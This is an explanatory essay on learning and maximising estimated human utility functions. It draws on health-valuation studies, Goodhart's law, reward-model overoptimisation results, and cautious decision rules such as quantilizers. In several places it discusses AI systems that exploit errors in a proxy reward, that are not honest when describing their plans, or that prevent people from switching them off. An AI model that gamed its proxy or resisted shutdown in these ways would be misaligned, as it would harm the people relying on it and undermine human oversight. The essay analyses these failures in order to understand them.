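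The best argument for the new policy is that it does better than the current rule on every outcome except miles in the simulation, so the exact weights hardly matter. If the other five weights keep their proportions, the weight on miles would have to rise from 0.04 to more than 0.54 before the current rule scored higher. However, the years of life gained are predictions from a statistical model, and the policies use the same predictions to choose patients. The policies will tend to choose patients whose benefit the model overestimates, so the real gain may be smaller.

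The researchers could test the function directly by showing people the results of several policies, without identifying the policies, and asking which results they prefer. They could then check whether the policy with the highest estimated utility is also the most popular.

### Trading years of life for health

Health economists face a similar task when they compare treatments for different illnesses. Many use the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about five areas of health: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the newer version, people rate each area on five levels, from no problems to extreme problems, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible health states. A "value set" assigns each state a utility, with full health at 1 and being dead at 0. Multiplying a state's utility by the years spent in it gives quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), so ten years at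 0.6 count as six QALYs.

The utilities usually come from the time trade-off:

1. The interviewer describes a health state and asks Anna to imagine living in it for ten years and then dying.
2. The interviewer offers her a shorter life in full health instead.
3. The interviewer varies the length of the healthy life until Anna finds the two lives equally good.
4. If that happens at six years, the state's utility is 6/10 = 0.6.

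This assumes that Anna values every year equally, however far away it is. It also fails if she would rather die at once than live in the state, because the healthy life can't be shorter than zero years. Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013), in *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, tested a solution with 121 people. For such states, the interviewer puts ten years of full health before the ten years of illness. Suppose Anna finds these 20 years as good as four years of full health. Then 10 + 10u = 4, so the utility u is −0.6. The lowest possible utility is −1, when she would give up all ten healthy years to avoid the illness.

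Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2023) planned a valuation in *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L*. Each interview began with practice tasks, the first about needing a wheelchair. The participant then valued ten states and saw the ranking their answers implied. They could mark any values they would now reconsider, and the researchers excluded those values without asking for new ones. The researchers also monitored the interviewers, counting an interview as poor if, for example, the ten tasks took less than five minutes in total. If at least 40% of an interviewer's interviews were poor, the researchers retrained the interviewer and dropped their data.

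*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) is based on interviews with 1,200 people in 2023. The worst health state has a utility of −0.567. Together, the participants valued only 102 of the 3,125 states, and a statistical model estimated the rest. An additive model needs 20 numbers to do this, four for each of the five dimensions. Each participant gave only ten answers, which are too few to determine 20 numbers, so the study describes the population's average preferences but cannot provide a utility function for any one participant.

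### Problems with the health values

An earlier study shows how badly such interviews can go. *Valuing health‐related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017) produced a value set for England from 996 people, who each completed ten time trade-offs and seven choices between states. A review, *The EQ-5D-5L Value Set for England*, found that 47% of them had valued more than a fifth of the states inconsistently, for instance by giving a worse state a higher value. Critics also noted that many answers fell on convenient values such as 1, 0.5 and 0. The original researchers, in a reply with the same main title, called many of the criticisms misleading or irrelevant. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service on which treatments to fund, declined to use the values.

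The English study put the worst state at −0.285, about half as far below death as the UK study did. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, applied both value sets to the same 7,169 people and found nearly equal average utilities, 0.891 with the UK values and 0.885 with the English ones. But among people who described their health as very bad, the averages were 0.243 and 0.313, respectively. An analyst who compared only the overall averages would miss this difference among the people most likely to need treatment.

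Cheng and colleagues point out that no external standard exists for deciding which value set is more accurate. Preferences also vary between countries. In *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study in Nigeria*, the worst state had a utility of −0.733, though differences in method may explain part of the gap between this and other countries' values.

Another problem is that the questions are about a person's own life, while the answers guide decisions about everyone's. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the London research organisation the Office of Health Economics, describes surveys that asked people how society should care for the dying. Many participants preferred improving patients' quality of life to extending their lives, whereas the new UK values tend to favour treatments that extend life. Both results can be correct, because people may want different things for themselves than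 for a health service. Zilberstein and colleagues avoided this mismatch by asking directly about the system.

Small differences in utility can decide whether patients get a medicine. On 27 August 2026, NICE adopted the UK values, replacing a set from the 1990s. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) analysed 39 past decisions and found that the new values lowered the cost per QALY of cancer medicines by a median of 12%. They raised it by a median of 59% for medicines that treat other conditions without extending life. A 59% increase would take a migraine medicine from £25,000 to £39,750 per QALY, above NICE's threshold of £25,000–£35,000.

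The new values lie closer together for mild and moderate illness, so the same relief of symptoms produces a smaller gain in utility. In *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, Lamb (2026) warns on behalf of the pharmaceutical industry that some patients could lose access to medicines. The industry has an interest in higher valuations, but NICE also accepts that people with some chronic and disabling conditions could be worse off.

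### How far these studies are from Armstrong's target

| | Heart transplants | UK health values | Armstrong's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose preferences guide the decision | The average of 26 people | The average of 1,200 people | One person |
| Attributes | 6 | 5 | Everything the person cares about |
| Questions per person | About 40 | 10 | Millions, nearly all unasked |
| Situations | Unfamiliar policies, described by six numbers | Illnesses, some hard to imagine | Any possible future |
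| Use of the result | A simulated policy | Funding decisions | A goal for a powerful AI system |

In both studies, experts chose the attributes before anyone answered a question, so participants only had to weigh them. Neither study attempted Armstrong's first step, finding a person's partial preferences. A participant who thought registered donors should get hearts first had no way to include this in their utility function. Meta-preferences were also almost absent. The closest equivalent was the stage in the UK interviews when people saw the ranking their answers implied and rejected some of those answers.

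Few participants are likely to have compared national transplant policies before, so the heart study shows that people can give fairly predictable answers about something new. But the policies differed only in the same six numbers, which limited how new the questions were. The researchers still had to extrapolate, because the current rule gained 4.53 years of life per heart and participants had only compared policies that gained 5 to 22. A linear function extends easily to a slightly lower number of years, but it doesn't help evaluate a future with artificial hearts, where the six outcomes might no longer describe what matters.

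The stakes in the two studies are already high, since transplant rules and funding decisions affect who lives. But institutions review both kinds of estimate and can reject them. NICE rejected the English values and kept the older ones for the years it took researchers to complete a better study. An AI system that used V_H as its goal would apply the estimate to all its decisions, including those nobody had thought to review.

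## Is a rough estimate good enough to act on?

Armstrong expects V_H to match U_H poorly by most formal measures, but he thinks that if an AI system maximised V_H, the resulting world would rank highly according to U_H.

### From approximate to safe

Armstrong's argument is about avoiding disasters. Suppose an AI system learns that people dislike pain and notices that relationships sometimes hurt. It might decide to end all meaningful contact between people. Armstrong reasons that a very intelligent system would see, as anyone can, that hardly anybody would want total loneliness. He finds it hard to imagine a failure that people would clearly recognise as contrary to U_H but a highly capable AI would not.

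One reader thought Armstrong wanted the utility function to be worked out by a separate procedure and then given to the AI system. In that case, the system's intelligence would not help, because the system would play no part in producing the function. Suppose V_H mistakenly assigns a utility of 0.9 to a world of total loneliness. A system whose goal is V_H may correctly predict that people would hate this world, but will still create it if no other option scores higher.

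Armstrong replied that the system should aim at U_H itself. Its designers would give it the definition of U_H, a way to link human concepts to the real world, and a set of acceptable approximation methods. Such a system would check the 0.9 and find it wrong, because people have many preferences against loneliness.

This reply saves the argument only for a system that aims at the ideal. The heart-transplant study produced a finished set of weights, and the neural network trained on them could not check whether they were right. Armstrong also accepts that more research is needed on how to make a system aim at the definition and on whether the definition captures what people care about.

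The argument covers only failures that people can recognise. Armstrong has written about "siren worlds", which look attractive on inspection but would be terrible to live in. He has also argued that anything terrible about a world could be described by someone. If he is right, a system that honestly describes its plans could reveal the problem, but a system that maximises V_H has no particular reason to describe them honestly.

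Another objection is that U_H may be the wrong target, since people have no true utility function to compare it with. Armstrong constructs U_H by a fixed procedure, so an analyst can still ask how close V_H comes to it. But a small error shows only that the calculation followed the procedure, which may itself be a poor one.

Armstrong hopes that the many arbitrary choices in the synthesis matter little and that every reasonable version avoids disaster. Designers could partly test this by building several versions of V_H, for example with different normalisation methods, and looking for outcomes that some versions rank highly and others rank near the bottom. A commenter on *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* suggests that people should instead learn how an AI system models cause and effect, so that they can make their own informed judgements.

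### How far apart are two utility functions?

The zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so an analyst must put two utility functions on the same scale before comparing them. Skalse and Abate do this for reward functions with STARC metrics, which remove differences that could never affect a decision, rescale what remains and then measure the distance between the results.

The choice of how to measure the distance between estimated and true utilities matters. Suppose there are 1,000 outcomes whose true utilities run from 0 to 1. Estimate A is wrong by 0.1 for every outcome, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Estimate B is exactly right for 999 outcomes but gives the worst one a utility of 1.1 instead of 0.

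| | Estimate A | Estimate B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.1 | 0.0011 |
| Square root of the average squared error | 0.1 | 0.035 |
| Largest error | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Regret from choosing the outcome with the highest estimate | At most 0.2 | 1 |

Estimate B is far better on average, and it ranks 99.8% of all pairs correctly, but anyone who acts on it will choose the worst outcome. A test on 100 randomly chosen pairs would probably miss the problem, because it would have only an 18% chance of including the overrated outcome. High accuracy in predicting a person's answers is therefore weak evidence that an estimate is safe to maximise.

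If no estimate is wrong by more than ε, the regret is at most 2ε, because the chosen outcome can be overrated by at most ε and the best one underrated by at most ε. The same limit applies to gambles, because an average of errors can't exceed the largest of them.

Chen and Liu use a measure of this kind, the Kolmogorov distance, the largest vertical gap between two utility curves. They prove limits on this gap for a given number of answers and show that an investment portfolio chosen with their estimate is robust to errors in the responses and in the curve. A rough estimate can be good enough here because every possible result is a sum of money within a known range, whereas nobody can check the largest error of a function that covers every possible future.

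Small errors can also build up over a series of decisions. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes an agent that must pass through an intermediate state to reach its goal. The estimated rewards are correct except at that state, which wrongly earns a twentieth of the goal's reward. If the goal is worth 100 points and takes about 1,000 steps to reach each time, pursuing it earns about 0.1 points per step. Waiting at the intermediate state seems to earn 5 points per step, so the agent stays there forever and never reaches the goal.

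### Choosing the highest estimate

Even when estimates are unbiased, someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will probably overestimate its utility. Suppose an analyst estimates the utility of 1,000 options, and the true utilities and the errors both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The option with the highest estimate probably has both a high true utility and a large positive error.

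If true utility and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, an estimate, which is their sum, has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the highest of 1,000 estimates averages 3.24 × √2 = 4.58. True utility and error have equal variance, so each accounts for half of this on average. The true utility of the option with the highest estimate therefore averages about 2.29, while that of the best available option averages 3.24.

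In the last column of the table, each option also has a one-in-1,000 chance of a large error, an estimate that is 10 too high.

| Options | Highest estimate | Its true utility | Best available | True utility of the choice with rare large mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 1.1 |

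If the errors are ordinary, searching more options still helps, because the true utility of the chosen option keeps rising even though it falls short of the estimate. But rare large errors can make searching 1,000 options worse than searching 100, because the wider search usually ends in choosing an overrated option. Whether more searching helps therefore depends on the most extreme errors, which the analyst knows least about.

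In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe both patterns as versions of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They call the disappointment caused by ordinary noise the most fundamental version, because it affects every inexact measure. In the extremal version, the measure reaches values so unusual that its normal relationship to the goal may no longer hold.

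The analyst can correct for ordinary noise by moving each estimate towards the average. This removes the disappointment, and it can change the choice only if some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose a familiar option has an estimate of 2 with an error of about 0.5, and an unfamiliar one has an estimate of 4 with an error of about 3. The corrected estimates are 1.6 and 0.4, so the analyst should pick the familiar option. But the correction works only if the analyst knows how large the errors usually are, including for options unlike any tested before.

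### When the estimate leaves something out

Leaving a good out of the utility function altogether can do more harm than estimating it noisily, because the system then has no reason to protect it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagine a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention and page space are limited, so the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and quality.

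Suppose revenue and quality each start at 2, and diversity and well-being each start at 6. The table shows what could happen as the system pursues its goal.

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | What the system maximises | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

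At first, the system uses spare attention, and everyone benefits. After the third row, the system takes more from the omitted goods than it adds to the included ones. The last step raises the system's score by 1% and lowers true utility by 12%.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system reaches a stable state, every omitted good is at its minimum. If one were higher, the system could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase something in its goal. They also show that, under certain conditions, true utility can fall below any given level if the omitted goods can fall far enough.

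In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that these conditions don't correctly identify when leaving out a good does harm. They exclude any utility function with a lowest possible value, although omitting a good can do harm under those functions too. They also don't guarantee harm, because the omitted good may not be able to fall very far. In Neth's example, utility is the sum of happiness and beauty, but the system maximises only happiness and ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at 0.

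| Starting point | Starting utility | Final utility | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness 3, beauty 3 | 6 | 4.25 | −1.75 |
| Happiness 2, beauty 2 | 4 | 4.25 | +0.25 |

The best possible state has a utility of about 6.6, so the regret is about 2.4 in both cases. But someone who starts at 4 still ends up slightly better off. So whether an estimate is good enough to act on depends partly on how good things already are.

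Neth proposes a simpler condition for harm. If some omitted good is above its minimum today, and every state with that good at its minimum would be worse than today, then maximising the incomplete function will eventually make things worse. The condition seems likely to hold for goods such as friendship or freedom, which few people would give up completely for any amount of something else. Neth's result doesn't show how soon the harm begins, however. The transplant function left out many things people might value, but the policies in that simulation could change only who received which heart, so most of those things were not at risk.

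### What happens when people optimise learned rewards

Developers of language models have measured these effects because they routinely train models against estimated preferences. They usually replace people with a large "gold" reward model that scores answers. They use its scores to generate comparisons between answers, train a smaller proxy model on those comparisons, and then choose answers that the proxy rates highly. The gold scores of the chosen answers show how much the optimisation has really achieved.

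In 2023, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. They measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which indicates how far the new pattern of answers has moved from the original one. The gold score initially rose with the square root of this divergence. They also varied the number of comparisons, but found no clear rule for its effect.

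Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose such a rule. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence, the achievable improvement grows roughly with

√(min(log M, K))

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. Further optimisation helps when K is smaller, but when log M is smaller, the comparisons can't support any more optimisation and the developer risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

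The rule comes from a model much like the example with 1,000 options, in which the true values are independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest. At most, then, the comparisons can identify the best of 2M answers, and the expected value of the best of n draws grows only with the square root of log n.

| Comparisons | Most the improvement can be, in standard deviations of true value |
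|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 4.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4 |

These figures are for the case where every answer is relevant to every request. In that case, 10,000 times as much data raises the limit by less than two-thirds.

The same model can be used to estimate how many answers are worth searching. A common method generates N answers and keeps the one the proxy rates highest. According to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), the KL divergence of this method is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers. With 100 comparisons, the limit on the improvement stops rising once the search covers about 550 answers. The paper also studies a softened version that usually picks highly rated answers but not always the top one, because choosing the top one from many can exploit errors in the proxy.

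Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 real requests and collected up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97–99% of the variation in the results. It fitted better than rules in which the improvement grew in proportion to the number of comparisons or to its square root, and it still held when the comparisons contained random errors.

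This is good evidence about optimising a proxy among ordinary answers. It is weaker evidence about a person's utility function, because the gold model is only an estimate of what people like. A function with a known shape could also do better than the independent values in the theory, because an answer about one option provides information about others. But the rule suggests that the right amount of optimisation depends on how much evidence supports the estimate. V_H would need to withstand far more optimisation than these proxies, even though it would be estimated from far fewer answers from the person concerned.

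Theoretical work also suggests this. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Marklund and colleagues in which an agent that chooses from a very large set of outcomes is highly likely to cause a catastrophe.

### Does stating the uncertainty solve the problem?

Armstrong argues that much of the danger comes from giving an AI system one best guess and leaving out everything its designers know about how that guess could be wrong. He imagines a robot that crosses a room to reach a flag. Its designers penalise it for running over a baby, so it avoids the baby but crushes some vases. If they add a penalty for crushing vases, the robot will damage something else they forgot to penalise.

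Armstrong would have the robot treat the baby as one example of the things people value. From other examples, it might learn that people value about one in six objects, each a tenth as much as the baby. Suppose the robot loses 100 points for hitting the baby, 10 for hitting another valued object, and 2 for driving around an object. The expected loss from hitting an unknown object is 10/6, or about 1.7 points, which is less than the 2 points for driving around it, so the robot drives over it.

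But people underestimate how much they will mind. Armstrong supposes that they first say one object in twelve matters, then one in nine, then one in six, when in fact one in three does. If the robot detects this pattern and moves straight to one in three, the expected loss becomes 3.3, and it drives around the object even though it cannot identify which objects matter.

In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong asks how much a system could gain from knowing only that maximising its estimate is harmful. If errors in either direction are equally likely, they cancel out, and the system should maximise the estimate. But if it knows that doing so would be worse than following some default plan, it can rule out every possible true function under which maximising the estimate would be at least as good as the default. For example, a factory might maximise pieces of straight metal when its owner wants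 nails. Knowing that this would be bad rules out the odd possibility that the owner wants even more metal and fewer nails.

Readers doubted that this one fact would help much, because the system could find a very different plan that scores highly and that the fact doesn't rule out. One reader also showed that the fact doesn't determine when the system should stop. Even the first step may do harm if resources are already fully used, and the system may never need to stop if they are unlimited.

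Abram Demski gives a broader reply in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. A Bayesian system gives each candidate utility function a probability and maximises the weighted average. Demski points out that an average of slightly wrong functions is another slightly wrong function. It may withstand more optimisation than any one of them, but could still fail badly if a powerful system maximised it.

Even if the true function is among the candidates, the system may sacrifice it. Suppose the true function has a probability of 0.4, another candidate has 0.6, and each gains utility in proportion to the resources the system devotes to it. The system will devote everything to the other candidate and leave the true function at its minimum. It is certain to raise the true function above its minimum only if that function's probability is above one half.

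Armstrong answered that this result depends on the shape of the functions. If each function's utility is the square root of its share of resources, the system maximises 0.4√s + 0.6√(1 − s), where s is the true function's share. The best s is 0.31, which gives the true function 55% of its maximum utility.

| Probability of the true function | Utility if returns are constant | Utility if returns diminish |
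|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 |

Armstrong thinks human values behave more like the last column. A world with twice as much friendship and no fun is much worse than one with some of each, so a system that accounts for this will avoid extremes. Giving the true function a low probability is still dangerous, and he worries that learning methods that favour simple functions will do so. He also requires the analyst to put the functions on comparable scales, because the system will otherwise concentrate on whichever is easiest to satisfy.

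A robot that is unsure which of two utility functions is right can sometimes compromise. Suppose it gives them probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%. An action that gives the likelier function a utility of 1 and the other 0 has an expected utility of 0.501. If another action gives the likelier function 0.7 and the other 0.5, its expected utility is 0.60, so the robot takes it. When the two functions directly oppose each other, no such action exists.

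Demski's remaining objection is that the true function may not be among the candidates, or may not exist. A system that uses Bayes' rule with the wrong candidates can remain biased however much it learns. Good calibration, meaning estimates that are not predictably too high or too low, helps with ordinary noise but not with extreme values that the system has rarely seen. Armstrong replied that a large enough set of candidates must include U_H, because his procedure defines it. Demski doubted that such a large set would be practical and preferred methods that work without it.

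The two largely agree that more information about the shape of human values reduces the danger, but neither has shown that such information removes it. *AISC team report* (2023) similarly concludes that maximising is safe when the system has well-calibrated beliefs about the true function, which is a very demanding condition. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong himself accepts that the problem always remains if the function leaves out a key variable. If a system's goal includes only economic output and human survival, no way of combining them will give any weight to happiness.

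Some doubt may also be permanent. In *Uncertainty versus fuzziness versus extrapolation desiderata*, Armstrong considers someone who has never thought about population ethics, the study of how many people there should be and how well off they should be. He imagines running a hundred reasonable simulations of this person learning about it. If the simulated versions of the person reach different conclusions, no further fact about the person will settle the matter. Armstrong calls this fuzziness and would keep it in the estimate. The AI researcher Wei Dai objected that the system might then waste enormous resources on values the person might have had but doesn't.

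### Cautious ways to decide

If the analyst can't remove the error, a cautious rule can limit the harm. Suppose two utility functions fit Carla's answers about evenings out, with an 80% chance that she likes crowds and a 20% chance that she hates them.

| Evening | Utility if she likes crowds | Utility if she hates crowds | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festival | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |
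| Concert | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Film | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The average favours the festival, the worst case favours the film, and minimax regret favours the concert.

The worst-case rule guarantees Carla at least 0.4, but she gives up 0.6 if she likes crowds, which she probably does. It also ignores probability, so one absurd utility function left in the set can determine every choice. Armstrong imagines a vast number of variables, of which only a few are essential. A worst-case system treats them all as essential, so if one is already below the acceptable level, the system will sacrifice almost everything else for a tiny chance of restoring it.

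Armstrong argues that any good reason for such caution can go into the Bayesian average instead, where the system can weigh it against other gains. One reader gave a case where this is difficult. A driver must cross a field where an enemy has placed landmines after trying to predict the route. Preparing for the worst is then sensible, because the enemy has chosen the worst positions for the driver. A powerful search that exploits errors in V_H might resemble this enemy, though without any intent to harm.

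Minimax regret is less cautious, but its choice depends on which options are on the list. Suppose a private recital becomes available, with a utility of 0 if Carla likes crowds and 1 if she hates them. The largest regret for the concert rises to 0.75, while the film's stays at 0.6. The rule therefore switches from the concert to the film, even though it doesn't choose the recital and we have learned nothing new about Carla.

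Armstrong gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations. This protects against strange plans that look wonderful only because of an error, but it also counts against good things that nobody has tried. It can weaken useful warnings too, since a person may be quite certain that some unfamiliar future would be horrible. Armstrong therefore suggests giving ambiguous extreme situations a small penalty that a strong enough reason could outweigh.

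Another approach limits how hard the system optimises. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes setting the limit according to how reliable the estimate is. One method, called a quantilizer, picks at random from the options with the highest estimates. When the estimate is sound, this gives slightly worse results than always taking the highest. In the example with 1,000 options and ordinary errors, picking from the top ten gives an average true utility of about 1.9, compared with 2.3 for always taking the highest. If exactly one option is overrated by 10, always taking the highest selects it every time and gets an average of 0. The quantilizer selects it one time in ten and gets an average of about 1.7.

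The system can also go back and ask Carla whether she likes crowds. She can then go to the festival if she does and the film if she doesn't, which raises her expected utility from 0.80 to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. The question is worth asking if the time and trouble of answering it reduce her utility by less than 0.08.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply this idea to the whole goal. At regular intervals, a person tells the system to trade between the attribute that currently adds the most utility for the resources it uses and the one that adds the least, while holding everything else constant. At the start of the website example, revenue adds three times as much as diversity, so the system should exchange some diversity for revenue. Under their assumptions, repeating this leads to the best possible state. Neth objects that the person must be able to measure every attribute and its effect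 on utility, and that someone who could do this would hardly need an incomplete goal.

Neth prefers the weaker rule of stopping as soon as things seem to be getting worse and then looking for a better estimate. The person only has to notice the direction of change, not its size. The rule suits public policies and narrow recommendations, where people can see the results and reverse them. It doesn't guarantee any improvement, since things may get worse from the first step. It also fails if the harm is permanent, if nobody notices it in time, or if the AI system prevents people from switching it off.
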